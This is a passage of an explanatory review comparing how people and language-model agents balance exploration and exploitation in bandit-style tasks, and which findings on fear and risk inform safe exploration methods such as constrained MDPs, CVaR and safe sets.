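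An information bonus works against the bias. After a first payout of 52, a UCB player with w = 1 would score the new arm at 60, which is more than 57, and would try it again. Random exploration also helps. Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learning is slow, imprecise or forgetful, but such learners also persist longer with bad options. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a bias remains even when learners try a poor-looking option less often instead of dropping it completely. Even among learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most underestimate an option's value.

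This bias may be worth accepting where a mistake could be fatal. Someone who wrongly avoids a safe mushroom misses a few meals, while someone who eats a poisonous one may die. But a person may also avoid a good option because of one unlucky result, and then never discover the error from their own experience. They can still discover it by watching other people try the option, which Mahajan and Seymour note is much safer than learning from one's own injuries.

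Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev found that people's willingness to try new options depended most on what usually happened when they tried one. People who learn this way could explore too little when new options are usually disappointing but occasionally excellent, and too much when new options are usually pleasant but occasionally disastrous.

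### Anxiety and directed exploration

Anxious people often avoid situations that are in fact safe, which prevents them from learning that they are safe. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model by Zorowitz and colleagues in which this avoidance comes from pessimism about one's own future choices. The model values a situation by mixing the best and worst things the person could do next:

value = (1 − β)·best + β·worst

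Suppose a path leads to a fork where a walker can either turn back, for an outcome of 0, or fall into danger, for an outcome of −10. When valuing the path, the walker gives the worse outcome a weight of β. A walker who expects to choose correctly has a β of 0 and sees no threat in the path. With a β of 0.3, the path has a value of −3, so the walker avoids it even though they could always turn back at the fork. Fear can spread in this way to places far from the danger.

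If anxiety makes people avoid the unknown, anxious people should show less directed exploration. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, gave the Horizon Task to 416 people. Those who felt more anxious at the time or had more symptoms of depression showed less directed exploration. But directed exploration was not related to people's general tendency to be anxious (trait anxiety), and it accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in current anxiety. Random exploration was not related to any of the symptoms.

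It is unclear whether this reflects avoidance. More anxious people had a slightly higher information bonus in short games (a correlation of 0.14) and about the same bonus as everyone else in long games (−0.04). Their score, the long-game bonus minus the short-game bonus, was therefore lower mostly because they sought information when it couldn't help them, rather than because they failed to seek it when it could.

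Other studies differ on whether anxiety increases or reduces exploration. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* linked physical symptoms of anxiety to less directed exploration. But *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* found six relevant studies, of which three linked anxiety to more exploration and three to less. The three that found more exploration all used bandit tasks with several options, while the others used foraging, Horizon or rapidly changing tasks. The studies also defined exploration differently, so they may not have measured the same behaviour.

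Most of this evidence is correlational. Anxiety may change how people explore, but people who explore too little may also become anxious because they never discover which situations are safe. To test the effect of anxiety directly, researchers have to raise or lower people's anxiety.

In *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders*, Li, Lavalley and colleagues (2024) had 61 people with anxiety or depressive disorders and 58 healthy people play the Horizon Task with and without added resistance that made it harder to breathe through a mask. In the patients, directed exploration fell from 5.7 to 4.9 when breathing was harder. It did not change reliably in the healthy group, and random exploration did not change reliably in either group.

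The drop is small, and the difference between the groups only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.048). Seven people, five of them patients, left the study because the breathing resistance was too uncomfortable, so the results may leave out those who reacted most strongly. Without the resistance, the patients showed more directed exploration than the healthy group, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues' results would suggest. One possible explanation is that worry makes people want more information, while bodily anxiety makes them less willing to look for it.

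*Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes* (2022) reports a different effect, also from laboratory studies that induced anxiety. The study found that both induced and trait anxiety made people seek more information after large changes in their surroundings, but not in general.

The options themselves were not dangerous in any of these experiments. When options are dangerous, avoiding one and learning about it can be separate choices. *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict* (Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a task that allows both. Players see up to twelve tokens worth 10 pence each, one of which may hide a bomb that costs 120 pence. They can take the gamble, reject it, or pay 20 pence to look under half of the tokens before deciding.

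Suppose there are twelve tokens and a 50 percent chance of a bomb. Taking or rejecting the gamble is then worth nothing on average. A player who pays to look first will find a bomb a quarter of the time and can reject the gamble. If the player finds no bomb, the chance that there is one falls to one in three, and the gamble is worth 40 pence on average. Looking is therefore worth 30 pence on average, or 10 pence after the fee, so the cautious choice is also the most profitable.

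Loh and colleagues scanned 20 people playing this game and found that activity in part of the hippocampus when people rejected a gamble varied with how anxious they were. This links anxiety to brain activity during avoidance, but doesn't show that anxious people explore less. A larger study could use the same three choices to test whether anxious people avoid only the gamble or also avoid finding out whether it is safe.

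## How does the exploration of AI agents compare with that of people?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions and responding to the results. Many current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. The agent's software describes the situation to the model, and the model writes what to do next.

Agents explore at two stages. During training, the model makes many attempts, and software adjusts it towards those that earned rewards. In use, the model usually stays fixed, and the agent relies only on its instructions and a record of its earlier actions to decide whether to repeat what worked or try something else. This second stage is the one that resembles a person choosing between slot machines.

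### Exploration during training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that language models explore during this training mainly because they pick their words partly at random. Developers can increase this random exploration by raising the randomness directly or by rewarding the model for keeping its choices varied. They can also give extra rewards for attempts unlike earlier ones, which is closer to people's attraction to novelty. Another method, tree search, tries several continuations from the same point in a solution and abandons those that fail.

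*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) lets the model learn how much randomness to use at each point in a text. This led to better reasoning and more stable training than a fixed amount of randomness did.

A model that explored during training won't necessarily explore in use. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in simulated environments without a task and counted how many of the important places, objects and situations they discovered. Qwen3-4B, a small model, found 28.5 percent on average, but only 18.8 percent after reinforcement learning on specific tasks. Rewarding only finished tasks may train a model not to explore.

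### Why temperature is not decision noise

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, and draws one token at random. Developers can set the temperature in this formula. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates its effect with four tokens that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. The formula gives them these probabilities:

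| Temperature | Score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The same formula describes human choices, but its scores are then the estimated payoffs of the options, whereas a language model's scores measure how well each token continues the text. An agent may write a paragraph of reasoning before it names an option, and a higher temperature can vary the wording of that paragraph without changing the option. For example, the agent might write "A has the higher average" instead of "Arm A has paid best so far" and still choose arm A.

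*Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) found that making an agent's tokens more random did not make its actions more random. It tested this by stopping the agent's response after each token, generating 20 different endings from that point, and counting the actions they led to.

Changing the temperature can have little effect even when a single token decides the action. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers told a model to give one of two answers 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but the scores of the two answers differed by 14.75. At that gap, the less likely answer would appear about once in 2.5 million draws at a temperature of 1, and about once in 1,600 at 2, the highest temperature the provider allowed. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17. When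 asked to flip a coin 200 times at a temperature of 1, the model answered heads 85 percent of the time.

Human decision noise also varies with the situation. It rises when more choices remain, and Luo and colleagues still found that rise when they used more flexible models. Developers usually set one fixed temperature, so an agent will explore more in a long game only if the model responds differently to the text.

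An agent can also have decision noise at a temperature of zero. As with people, any habit that the researchers' model leaves out counts as noise, such as always picking the first option on a list. Estimates of an agent's "random exploration" therefore measure how poorly value and uncertainty predict its choices, which may have little to do with its temperature.

### Early tests with human tasks

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz gave a written version of the Horizon Task to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 earned reasonable rewards but showed little directed exploration. *CogBench* (2024) included the Horizon Task in a set of psychology experiments for language models.

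Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 explore from context alone, using a description of the task and a record of past choices. Karim and Keon (2026) recount in *Explore or Confirm?* that only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results.

Small changes in wording also affected how well models of that period explored. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandit tasks with three and five arms. When prompted to maximise reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", models often settled early on a worse arm. Prompting them to do so "by finding out which arm has" that probability clearly improved their exploration, and GPT-4 did best. In a two-armed version, GPT-4 was competitive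 with UCB and Thompson sampling when the arms' chances of paying out differed by at least 40 percentage points, but it struggled when they differed by 20.

The first prompt could easily be read as an instruction to pick the best-looking arm, so the result shows that these models needed to be told to explore, but not that they were unable to explore.

### Measuring both kinds of exploration in models

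Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to the human research in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. They used existing data from 45 people who had played Gershman's two-armed task and 31 who had played a restless four-armed bandit, and gave written versions of both tasks to language models. They tested three ordinary models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1). The researchers then estimated each player's decision noise, information bonus and tendency to repeat choices.

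In the two-armed task, the ordinary models chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. Asking them to think aloud made their choices more like people's, and more reasoning had the same effect on the reasoning models. At its higher reasoning setting, o3-mini showed more directed and less random exploration than people did.

The restless bandit was harder for the models. People's information bonus was about 0.9 points for each point of σ. Writing out their reasoning raised the bonus for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but it stayed below zero, so they still favored arms with less uncertain rewards. The reasoning models also showed much less directed exploration than people. People lost the least reward overall, although some models came close when they reasoned more.

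However, a negative bonus does not by itself distinguish these models from people. In the earlier comparison of three bandit tasks, a larger group of people also avoided uncertain arms, on average, in a restless bandit. It is safer to conclude that these models explored less usefully than the particular people they were compared with.

### Settling on one of two identical options

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose between two planets that might contain gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 choices in every condition. In one condition, each planet had gold 25 percent of the time.

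In an earlier experiment, people split their choices between two equal options almost evenly, 49 to 51 percent on average. The models' averages were also not far from even. Depending on the settings, DeepSeek chose the first planet 50 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 55 percent and Gemini 61 percent. But the share of choices going to one planet varied more across the models' games, with a standard deviation of 40 to 45 percentage points, than across people, where it was 18 points. The maximum possible is 50 points, which occurs when half the games use only one planet and half use only the other. At a temperature of zero, the models made at least 80 percent of their choices on one planet in 90 to 97 percent of games.

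The models nearly always started with the first planet on the list. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek and Gemini then switched after only 3 percent of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent. This persistence did no harm because the planets were equally good, but the models had too little information to determine that.

In another condition, one planet paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. At a temperature of zero, the models chose the better planet in at least 95 percent of trials. But they also tended to try that planet first, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have switched to it if they had started with the worse one.

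Raising the temperature only partly changed this behaviour. With equal planets, Gemini split its choices evenly on average at a temperature of 2, but the standard deviation across games was still 36 points, twice that of people. With unequal planets, the same temperature cut Gemini's choices of the better planet from 98 to 65 percent, and the number of times it found gold from 74 to 50 per game. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to invalid answers, but these made up about 2 percent of the total, so they could directly account for only about two of the 24 missing finds. Most of the extra variation seems to have been wasteful switching, as Gemini left a planet 32 percent of the time after finding gold there.

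Wang and colleagues attribute the language models' persistence to slow learning and almost no decision noise. But their model of choice limits how strongly values can influence choices. At that limit, it would choose a planet with a value of 0.25 over an untried planet with a value of 0 only 78 percent of the time. The language models stayed with their planet far more often than that, even after failures, so they probably also had a separate tendency to repeat their last choice. The researchers suggest adding this tendency to the model of choice in future work.

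The models also had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first. The experiment is therefore a good test of their immediate preferences, but it may not show how agents behave when they can reason before acting. Models do commit early in other tasks, though. In one task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models searched for the highest point on a hidden curve. They often found a minor peak and spent most of their remaining tries close to it. Simple programs that explored first and then exploited did better in every task in the paper.

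### Names and negative numbers

UCB and Thompson sampling receive only numbers, but a language model also reads the names of the options. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how these names affect exploration in OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In one version, the models chose among three fields with average yields of 75, 50 and 25. The fields' names were either random strings of characters or labels such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The labels matched the yields in some games, and in others the researchers swapped the labels of the best and worst fields.

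The table shows how much reward each player lost when yields did not vary. A player who always chose the best field would score 0, and one who always chose the worst would score 1.

| Player | Random names | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

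With random names, Qwen and Gemini did as well as UCB. Meaningful names made Qwen and OLMo explore less, which helped when the names were accurate but hurt their performance badly when they were not. Trying each field once would have exposed the swapped labels, but OLMo chose the worst field almost every time. Gemini nearly ignored these labels, but when it recommended clothes to users, misleading descriptions raised its loss to 0.56.

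Negative rewards made the models explore more. Austin and colleagues made the model choose the option with the most attractive name first, varied its reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then tried another option. They suggest that models learn from ordinary text to treat a negative number as a bad result, even in a game where every option loses points. People also switch more when they face losses, and this may be partly because they too have mistaken expectations.

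No people took part in this experiment, so it can't show that models rely on names more than people do. It would also be sensible for a person to start with a field called "Productive Grassland" instead of one called "Arid Desert". Names can help when there are too many options to try. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that language models were good at suggesting which options to explore in large sets with meaningful names, but worse than a simple statistical method at using the results.

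### Deciding what to learn next

In a bandit task, an agent can do badly because it collects the wrong information or because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these two causes. Players had four buttons that flashed red or green. One flashed red 90 percent of the time, and the other three half the time. Players pressed buttons 2 to 15 times, earning nothing, and then had to name the unusual one.

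The best strategy is to keep pressing the button most likely to be the unusual one. After one red flash from button A, the chance that A is the unusual button rises from 25 to 37.5 percent, and after a second, to 52 percent. If A then flashes green, another button becomes the most likely, and the player should switch.

Forty-six people played 100 games each and named the right button about 61 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the best possible player. The best language model, GPT-5 mini, named it about as often as people did. The researchers tested 36 combinations of models and settings. In all 36, the model made worse choices than people about which buttons to press, and the difference was statistically significant in 35.

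Extended reasoning helped the models draw correct conclusions more than it helped them choose which buttons to press. Across eight models, it reduced the loss in success rate from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor button choices by 3.0. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. This is the opposite of settling too early on one option, so not every model's weakness is too little exploration.

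Karim and Keon found errors in both directions in a more realistic task. They gave agents 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. Each measurement was slightly noisy, so an agent had to choose between testing a new variant and repeating a test on a promising one. Karim and Keon compared the agents with a simple program that mostly tried small changes to its best variant so far and re-tested that variant a fixed number of times per round. They tuned that number for each task, an advantage the agents didn't have. The table shows results for an artificial set of variants and for GB1, a real protein. The best variant in each has a value of 8.76.

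| Player | Re-tests, artificial set | Final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different variants in 60 measurements. It and the other two models that re-tested most seem to have been unable to think of new variants to try. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten untried variants, they re-tested much less, and the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 on GB1 improved by more than 3 points. Giving them a summary of past results hardly changed how often they re-tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little. In 78 percent of attempts on the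 artificial set, it had measured its final pick only once, so it often chose a variant because of a single lucky reading.

A model's stated plans may not reveal these errors. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the strength of reasoning models' stated intent to explore with the novelty of their next experiments. The two were unrelated on two of three measures and weakly related on the third. All three relationships became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

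People and models also explore differently when nobody tells them what to find out. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan and Xie, 2025) compared them in a game where players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception. The weaker models mainly chose elements whose results were uncertain, while people also considered which elements might open up further combinations.

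*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, in a game where players chose which of six potions to learn to brew. People gradually learned several potions and differed widely in which they chose. Most models found one recipe and kept repeating it, or performed poorly. The conclusion was the same for GPT-5.4, a later model that played the same on-screen version as the people. But since players earned nothing for learning more potions, repeating a success was a reasonable way to follow the instructions.

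### Do the differences still hold for the newest models?

Most of these experiments used models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026, and results in this area can go out of date within months. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures how many actions a player needs to solve each game the first time they see it. When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to R&D World.

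By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. In its November results, GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7 percent. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 2.8 percent in October, so success still depends heavily on the model.

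Performance also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between actions, but at most 62.7 percent when it could keep only its own notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6. Many of the bandit experiments call the model afresh for each choice and give it only a list of past results, so they may underestimate how well models would explore in a well-designed agent.

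The ARC-AGI-3 games do not test everything that bandit tasks do. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one try is enough to learn it, and a player never has to decide whether a good result was luck. Good planning can also reduce the number of actions a player needs, just as good exploration can. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but in Karim and Keon's noisy task its final pick was worse than the simple program's on the artificial set and about as good on GB1. That experiment gave the model no memory beyond the list of results, so its performance there is not directly comparable with its ARC-AGI-3 score.

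The strongest models therefore no longer need more trial and error than people to understand an unfamiliar environment, at least where results are predictable. The difference between temperature and decision noise still holds, because it follows from how language models produce text. There is also good evidence that names, wording and the order of options can change how models explore. These effects were much smaller in some models than in others, and few of the experiments included people for comparison.

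The other differences are well supported only for the models tested. GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries settled on one of two equal options when they had to answer without reasoning. Models up to GPT-5 were worse than people at choosing what to sample. No published experiment seems to have repeated these tests with GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, or checked whether these models explore more when they have more choices left, as people do in the Horizon Task.

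## Which human findings could help an AI agent explore cautiously?

An agent that learns by trial and error can make mistakes whose harm far outweighs the value of the information it gains. Mahajan and Seymour compare how engineers and animals deal with this problem. A designer can either change the agent's goal so that it treats harm differently, or keep the goal and steer the agent away from dangerous actions while it learns.

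Their review covers many similarities between engineering methods and findings about people and animals, but a similarity doesn't show that engineers learned anything from the findings. The findings inspired few of the methods, and only those few are examples of transfer from people or animals to machines. In the other cases, engineers developed a similar method independently, or psychologists borrowed an existing method to describe behaviour. The agents in the tests below were also fairly small programs that controlled robots or moved through simulated worlds, not language models.

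### Keeping harm separate from reward

Animals seem to learn about pain and rewards through partly different systems. Most learning programs instead treat harm as a negative reward, so a large enough gain can cancel it out. That is why the greedy player in the earlier example accepted a 1 percent chance of losing 500 points.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in which each action can bring a reward and change the situation. The constrained version gives each action a cost as well, and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that will

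maximise E[sum of γᵗ·r(t)] while keeping E[sum of γᵗ·c(t)] ≤ b

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, c(t) is the harm at that step, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later steps. The budget b is the most harm the designer will accept on average.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns 30 points and averages 0.5 collisions per trip, or a long route, which earns 10 points and averages 0.1. If the robot loses 20 points per collision, the short route earns a net average of 20 points and the long one 8, so the robot always takes the short route. If it is instead limited to an average of 0.2 collisions per trip, it does best by taking the short route on a quarter of its trips, which earns 15 points on average. Raising the reward for the short route to 3,000 points wouldn't change that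 share, because the collision limit would stay the same.

The budget limits only the average amount of harm, so the robot in the example still takes the dangerous route on about one trip in four. This may be acceptable for scratches and wear, but not for an accident that must never happen.

Training can be difficult too. The software usually enforces the budget through a penalty that it raises when the agent exceeds its harm budget and lowers when the agent stays under it. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) used this approach to train a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the figure switched back and forth between walking normally and lying on the ground, so it rarely walked and respected the limit at the same time. Averaging several runs hid these swings and made the results look stable. Moskovitz and colleagues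 developed a training method that avoids the swings and proved that it settles on a solution.

Constrained decision processes come from engineering, but Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the brain may do something similar by using a separate fear system to limit pain.

Robot designers have already borrowed an idea from animal brains by giving robots separate learners for reward and punishment. The design in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) builds on an earlier one called MaxPain, which was inspired by the separate mechanisms for reward and pain in animal brains. One learner estimates future rewards and the other estimates future punishments. The program derives a reward-seeking policy from the first and a pain-avoiding policy from the second, then combines the two to choose an action.

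When looking ahead, the reward learner values each situation by the best action available there, while the punishment learner uses the worst. Danger at the edge of a cliff therefore also affects the punishment learner's estimates for the path leading there. In Zorowitz and colleagues' model of anxiety, a similar spread of fear makes people avoid too much.

A robot that avoids pain collects few examples of it, so its punishment learner has little data to train on. Wang and Uchibe therefore sorted the robot's experiences into two stores, and trained the punishment learner on experiences that a robot seeking pain would have been likely to produce. In simulated mazes, a small wheeled robot called Turtlebot 3 performed better with two stores than with one. This comparison shows how to train a separate punishment learner, but not how much the robot gains from having one. Mahajan and Seymour report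 more direct evidence from earlier tests with a TurtleBot, in which learning early to avoid pain helped the robot reach its goals later.

Later rewards can't erase what such a robot has learned about pain. But because the program combines the two policies, the robot can still enter a painful place if it is attracted strongly enough to a reward. A budget would limit how often this happens.

### Becoming less cautious as surprises become rarer

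In the fear-and-reward model, fear has more influence when recent outcomes have been surprising. The experiment with virtual jellyfish gave only weak evidence that people behave this way, but a similar rule had already worked in artificial agents. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, Gehring and Precup (2013) proposed that an agent should prefer actions whose effects it can predict. They cite no psychology, so their method did not come from the idea about fear.

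Their program gives each action in each situation a controllability score, C, and updates it after every outcome:

new C = C − α·(|δ| + C)

The surprise δ (delta) is the change in the agent's expectation after it sees the outcome, and the vertical bars mean that only its size matters. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If C starts at 0, α is 0.1 and every surprise has a size of 5, C falls to −0.5, then to −0.95, and eventually settles at −5. If the surprises become smaller, C rises back towards 0.

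The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q + κ·C

where Q is the estimated value and κ (kappa) sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose one route has a value of −10 and a controllability of −6, and another has a value of −12 and a controllability of −1. With κ at 0, the agent takes the route worth −10. With κ at 0.5, the scores are −13 and −12.5, so it takes the more predictable route.

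Gehring and Precup tested the method in a grid of 18 by 18 squares with several slippery patches. The agent lost 1 point each time it left an ordinary square. Leaving a slippery square also lost it 1 point on average, but the result could be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 10. The cautious agent learned faster than an ordinary one, and its results varied less.

A harder test used a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random winds. The agent could choose among 256 combinations of controls, and a single bad choice could crash the helicopter. Gehring and Precup compared 50 training runs of each version and found that both cautious versions learned to stay in the air much faster than the ordinary one. They had tuned the other settings for the ordinary version, so the comparison did not favour the cautious ones.

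The most cautious version, with κ at 50, improved very quickly at first but explored too little and ended with a worse policy than it could have found. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering κ during training. The penalty already shrinks as the agent learns, because better estimates lead to smaller surprises, but it never disappears in an environment that is partly random.

Like the fear-and-reward model, the score can't distinguish the agent's ignorance from chance, or good surprises from bad ones. It therefore discourages exploration even where another try would teach the agent a lot. It works best in environments like the helicopter's, where surprises are often dangerous and the agent can put off an unfamiliar action until it knows more.

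### Weighing the worst outcomes

Some people and animals seem to care more about the worst possible outcomes than about the average outcome. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) formalizes this attitude by averaging only the worst outcomes, and the designer chooses what share of outcomes to count.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 points with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. Its average is 4.5 points, so an agent that maximises the average prefers it to a guaranteed 3 points. The table shows how agents that consider only the worst outcomes evaluate the gamble.

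| Share of outcomes considered | Value of the gamble | Value of the certain 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 | 3 |
| Worst 50% | −1 | 3 |
| Worst 10% | −45 | 3 |
| Worst 5% | −100 | 3 |

The worst 10 percent of outcomes is half losses and half gains, so its average is −45. In this example, an agent that considers less than about the worst 79 percent of outcomes will turn the gamble down.

CVaR can still miss very rare disasters. If the chance of losing 100 points were only 1 in 10,000, the worst 5 percent of outcomes would be almost all gains and would average about 9.8 points. The agent would accept the gamble even if the loss would destroy it, unless the designer gave destruction a much larger negative value.

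When a task has several steps, the designer also has to decide whether to fix the level of risk once at the start or reapply it at every step. Suppose something goes wrong 5 percent of the time at each of two steps. An agent that considers only the worst 5 percent of outcomes at each step values the plan as if both steps will go wrong, although the chance of that is only 1 in 400. But reapplying the rule doesn't always make behaviour more cautious. Mahajan and Seymour cite early results from a balloon-pumping game in which fixing the level once led to more caution within a single trial.

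Researchers in reinforcement learning were using CVaR by 2012, and psychologists later adopted it to model behaviour. Mahajan and Seymour report that Gagne and Dayan applied it in 2021 to people's choices in a task with two successive decisions, and found that many people were highly averse to risk. Shen and Dayan later used it to describe how mice explore an unfamiliar object that might be dangerous. They could account for the range from brave to timid mice by varying the share of outcomes the model included and the animals' starting beliefs about danger.

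For an agent, the main cost of CVaR is that bad outcomes are rare, so it takes a long time to learn about them. If only the worst 5 percent matter, 19 outcomes out of 20 say little about how bad that 5 percent is. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved a limit on how fast any agent can learn in a bandit task with this goal. They measured regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible choices. In the hardest problems, regret must be at least proportional to

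√(A·K/τ)

where A is the number of options, K is the number of attempts and τ (tau) is the share of outcomes that counts. Reducing τ from 100 to 5 percent makes this limit about 4.5 times as large. To bring the average regret per attempt down to the same level, the agent would need about 20 times as many attempts.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a version of UCB with a suitable information bonus reaches this limit. An agent can therefore give most weight to bad outcomes and still explore options it has little information about.

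### Looking for information only where it is safe

If an agent's score for an option includes both an information bonus to encourage curiosity and an uncertainty penalty to encourage caution, the two partly cancel out. The agent can avoid this by checking options for safety first and applying the bonus only to those that pass.

In the example below, an option is safe if its lower bound, Q − 3σ, is at least 50. The information bonus is one σ.

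| Option | Estimated value | σ | Lower bound | Value plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 62 | 1 | 59 | 63 |
| H | 61 | 3 | 52 | 64 |
| J | 65 | 6 | 47 | 71 |

UCB would choose J, which isn't in the safe set. An agent that always picks the highest lower bound would choose G and learn little. An agent that applies the bonus only inside the safe set would choose H, the safe option it has most to learn about.

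The safe-optimisation algorithm works in a similar way. It predates the experiments in which Schulz and colleagues compared people with it, so this is another case of researchers using an engineering method to describe people. The players showed little interest in expanders, so an agent modelled on them would lack the part of the algorithm that enlarges its safe set.

The method also depends on prior knowledge. To begin, the agent needs at least one option that it knows to be safe. It also needs a way to judge options it has never tried, such as the similarity between neighbouring positions in Schulz and colleagues' task. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that methods for avoiding violations altogether often require assumptions of this kind. Some assume that danger varies in a regular way, and others that the agent knows a safe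 action for every situation or a complete safe policy.

Even when these assumptions hold, the agent may miss the best option. If a dangerous region separates that option from everything the agent knows to be safe, the agent may never collect enough evidence to try it.

### Starting out wary

Many animals are afraid of new things, which protects them before they have learned what is dangerous. A designer can give an agent similar protection by setting low starting estimates for untried actions. Some programs do the opposite and use inflated starting estimates to encourage exploration.

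The biological finding and the method developed separately. Mahajan and Seymour explain fear of new things in terms of starting values, and connect it with dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum. They note that a single low starting value can't explain why animals often approach a new object, retreat and approach again. They suggest that animals combine several sets of values with different starting points, and weight each set according to their current belief about the threat. An agent built on this idea could become bolder when the signs of danger disappear, without relearning every value.

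People can be optimistic about new things. In Cockburn and colleagues' casino task, they seemed to start with inflated estimates of how much unfamiliar slot machines would pay. But trying a new machine risked only a missed dollar, whereas an unfamiliar object could injure a mouse. Which finding an agent should imitate therefore depends on how much harm something new could do.

Low starting values can also make the hot stove effect worse. Suppose a familiar action earns 57 points and an untried one would earn 60, but the agent's starting estimate for the new action is 40. A greedy agent will never try the new action, so it won't get the reward that could correct its estimate. The agent needs another source of information about which new actions are worth trying.

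Demonstrations can provide that information. In apprenticeship learning, a teacher performs the task several times and the agent bases its first estimates on what the teacher did. The agent then spends less time on random actions in the dangerous early stage. People also learn from other people's mistakes, which Mahajan and Seymour present as a parallel to the method, not its origin. They warn that early knowledge of either kind can mislead an agent when conditions change, and they give no figures for how much harm it prevents.

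### Asking before trying

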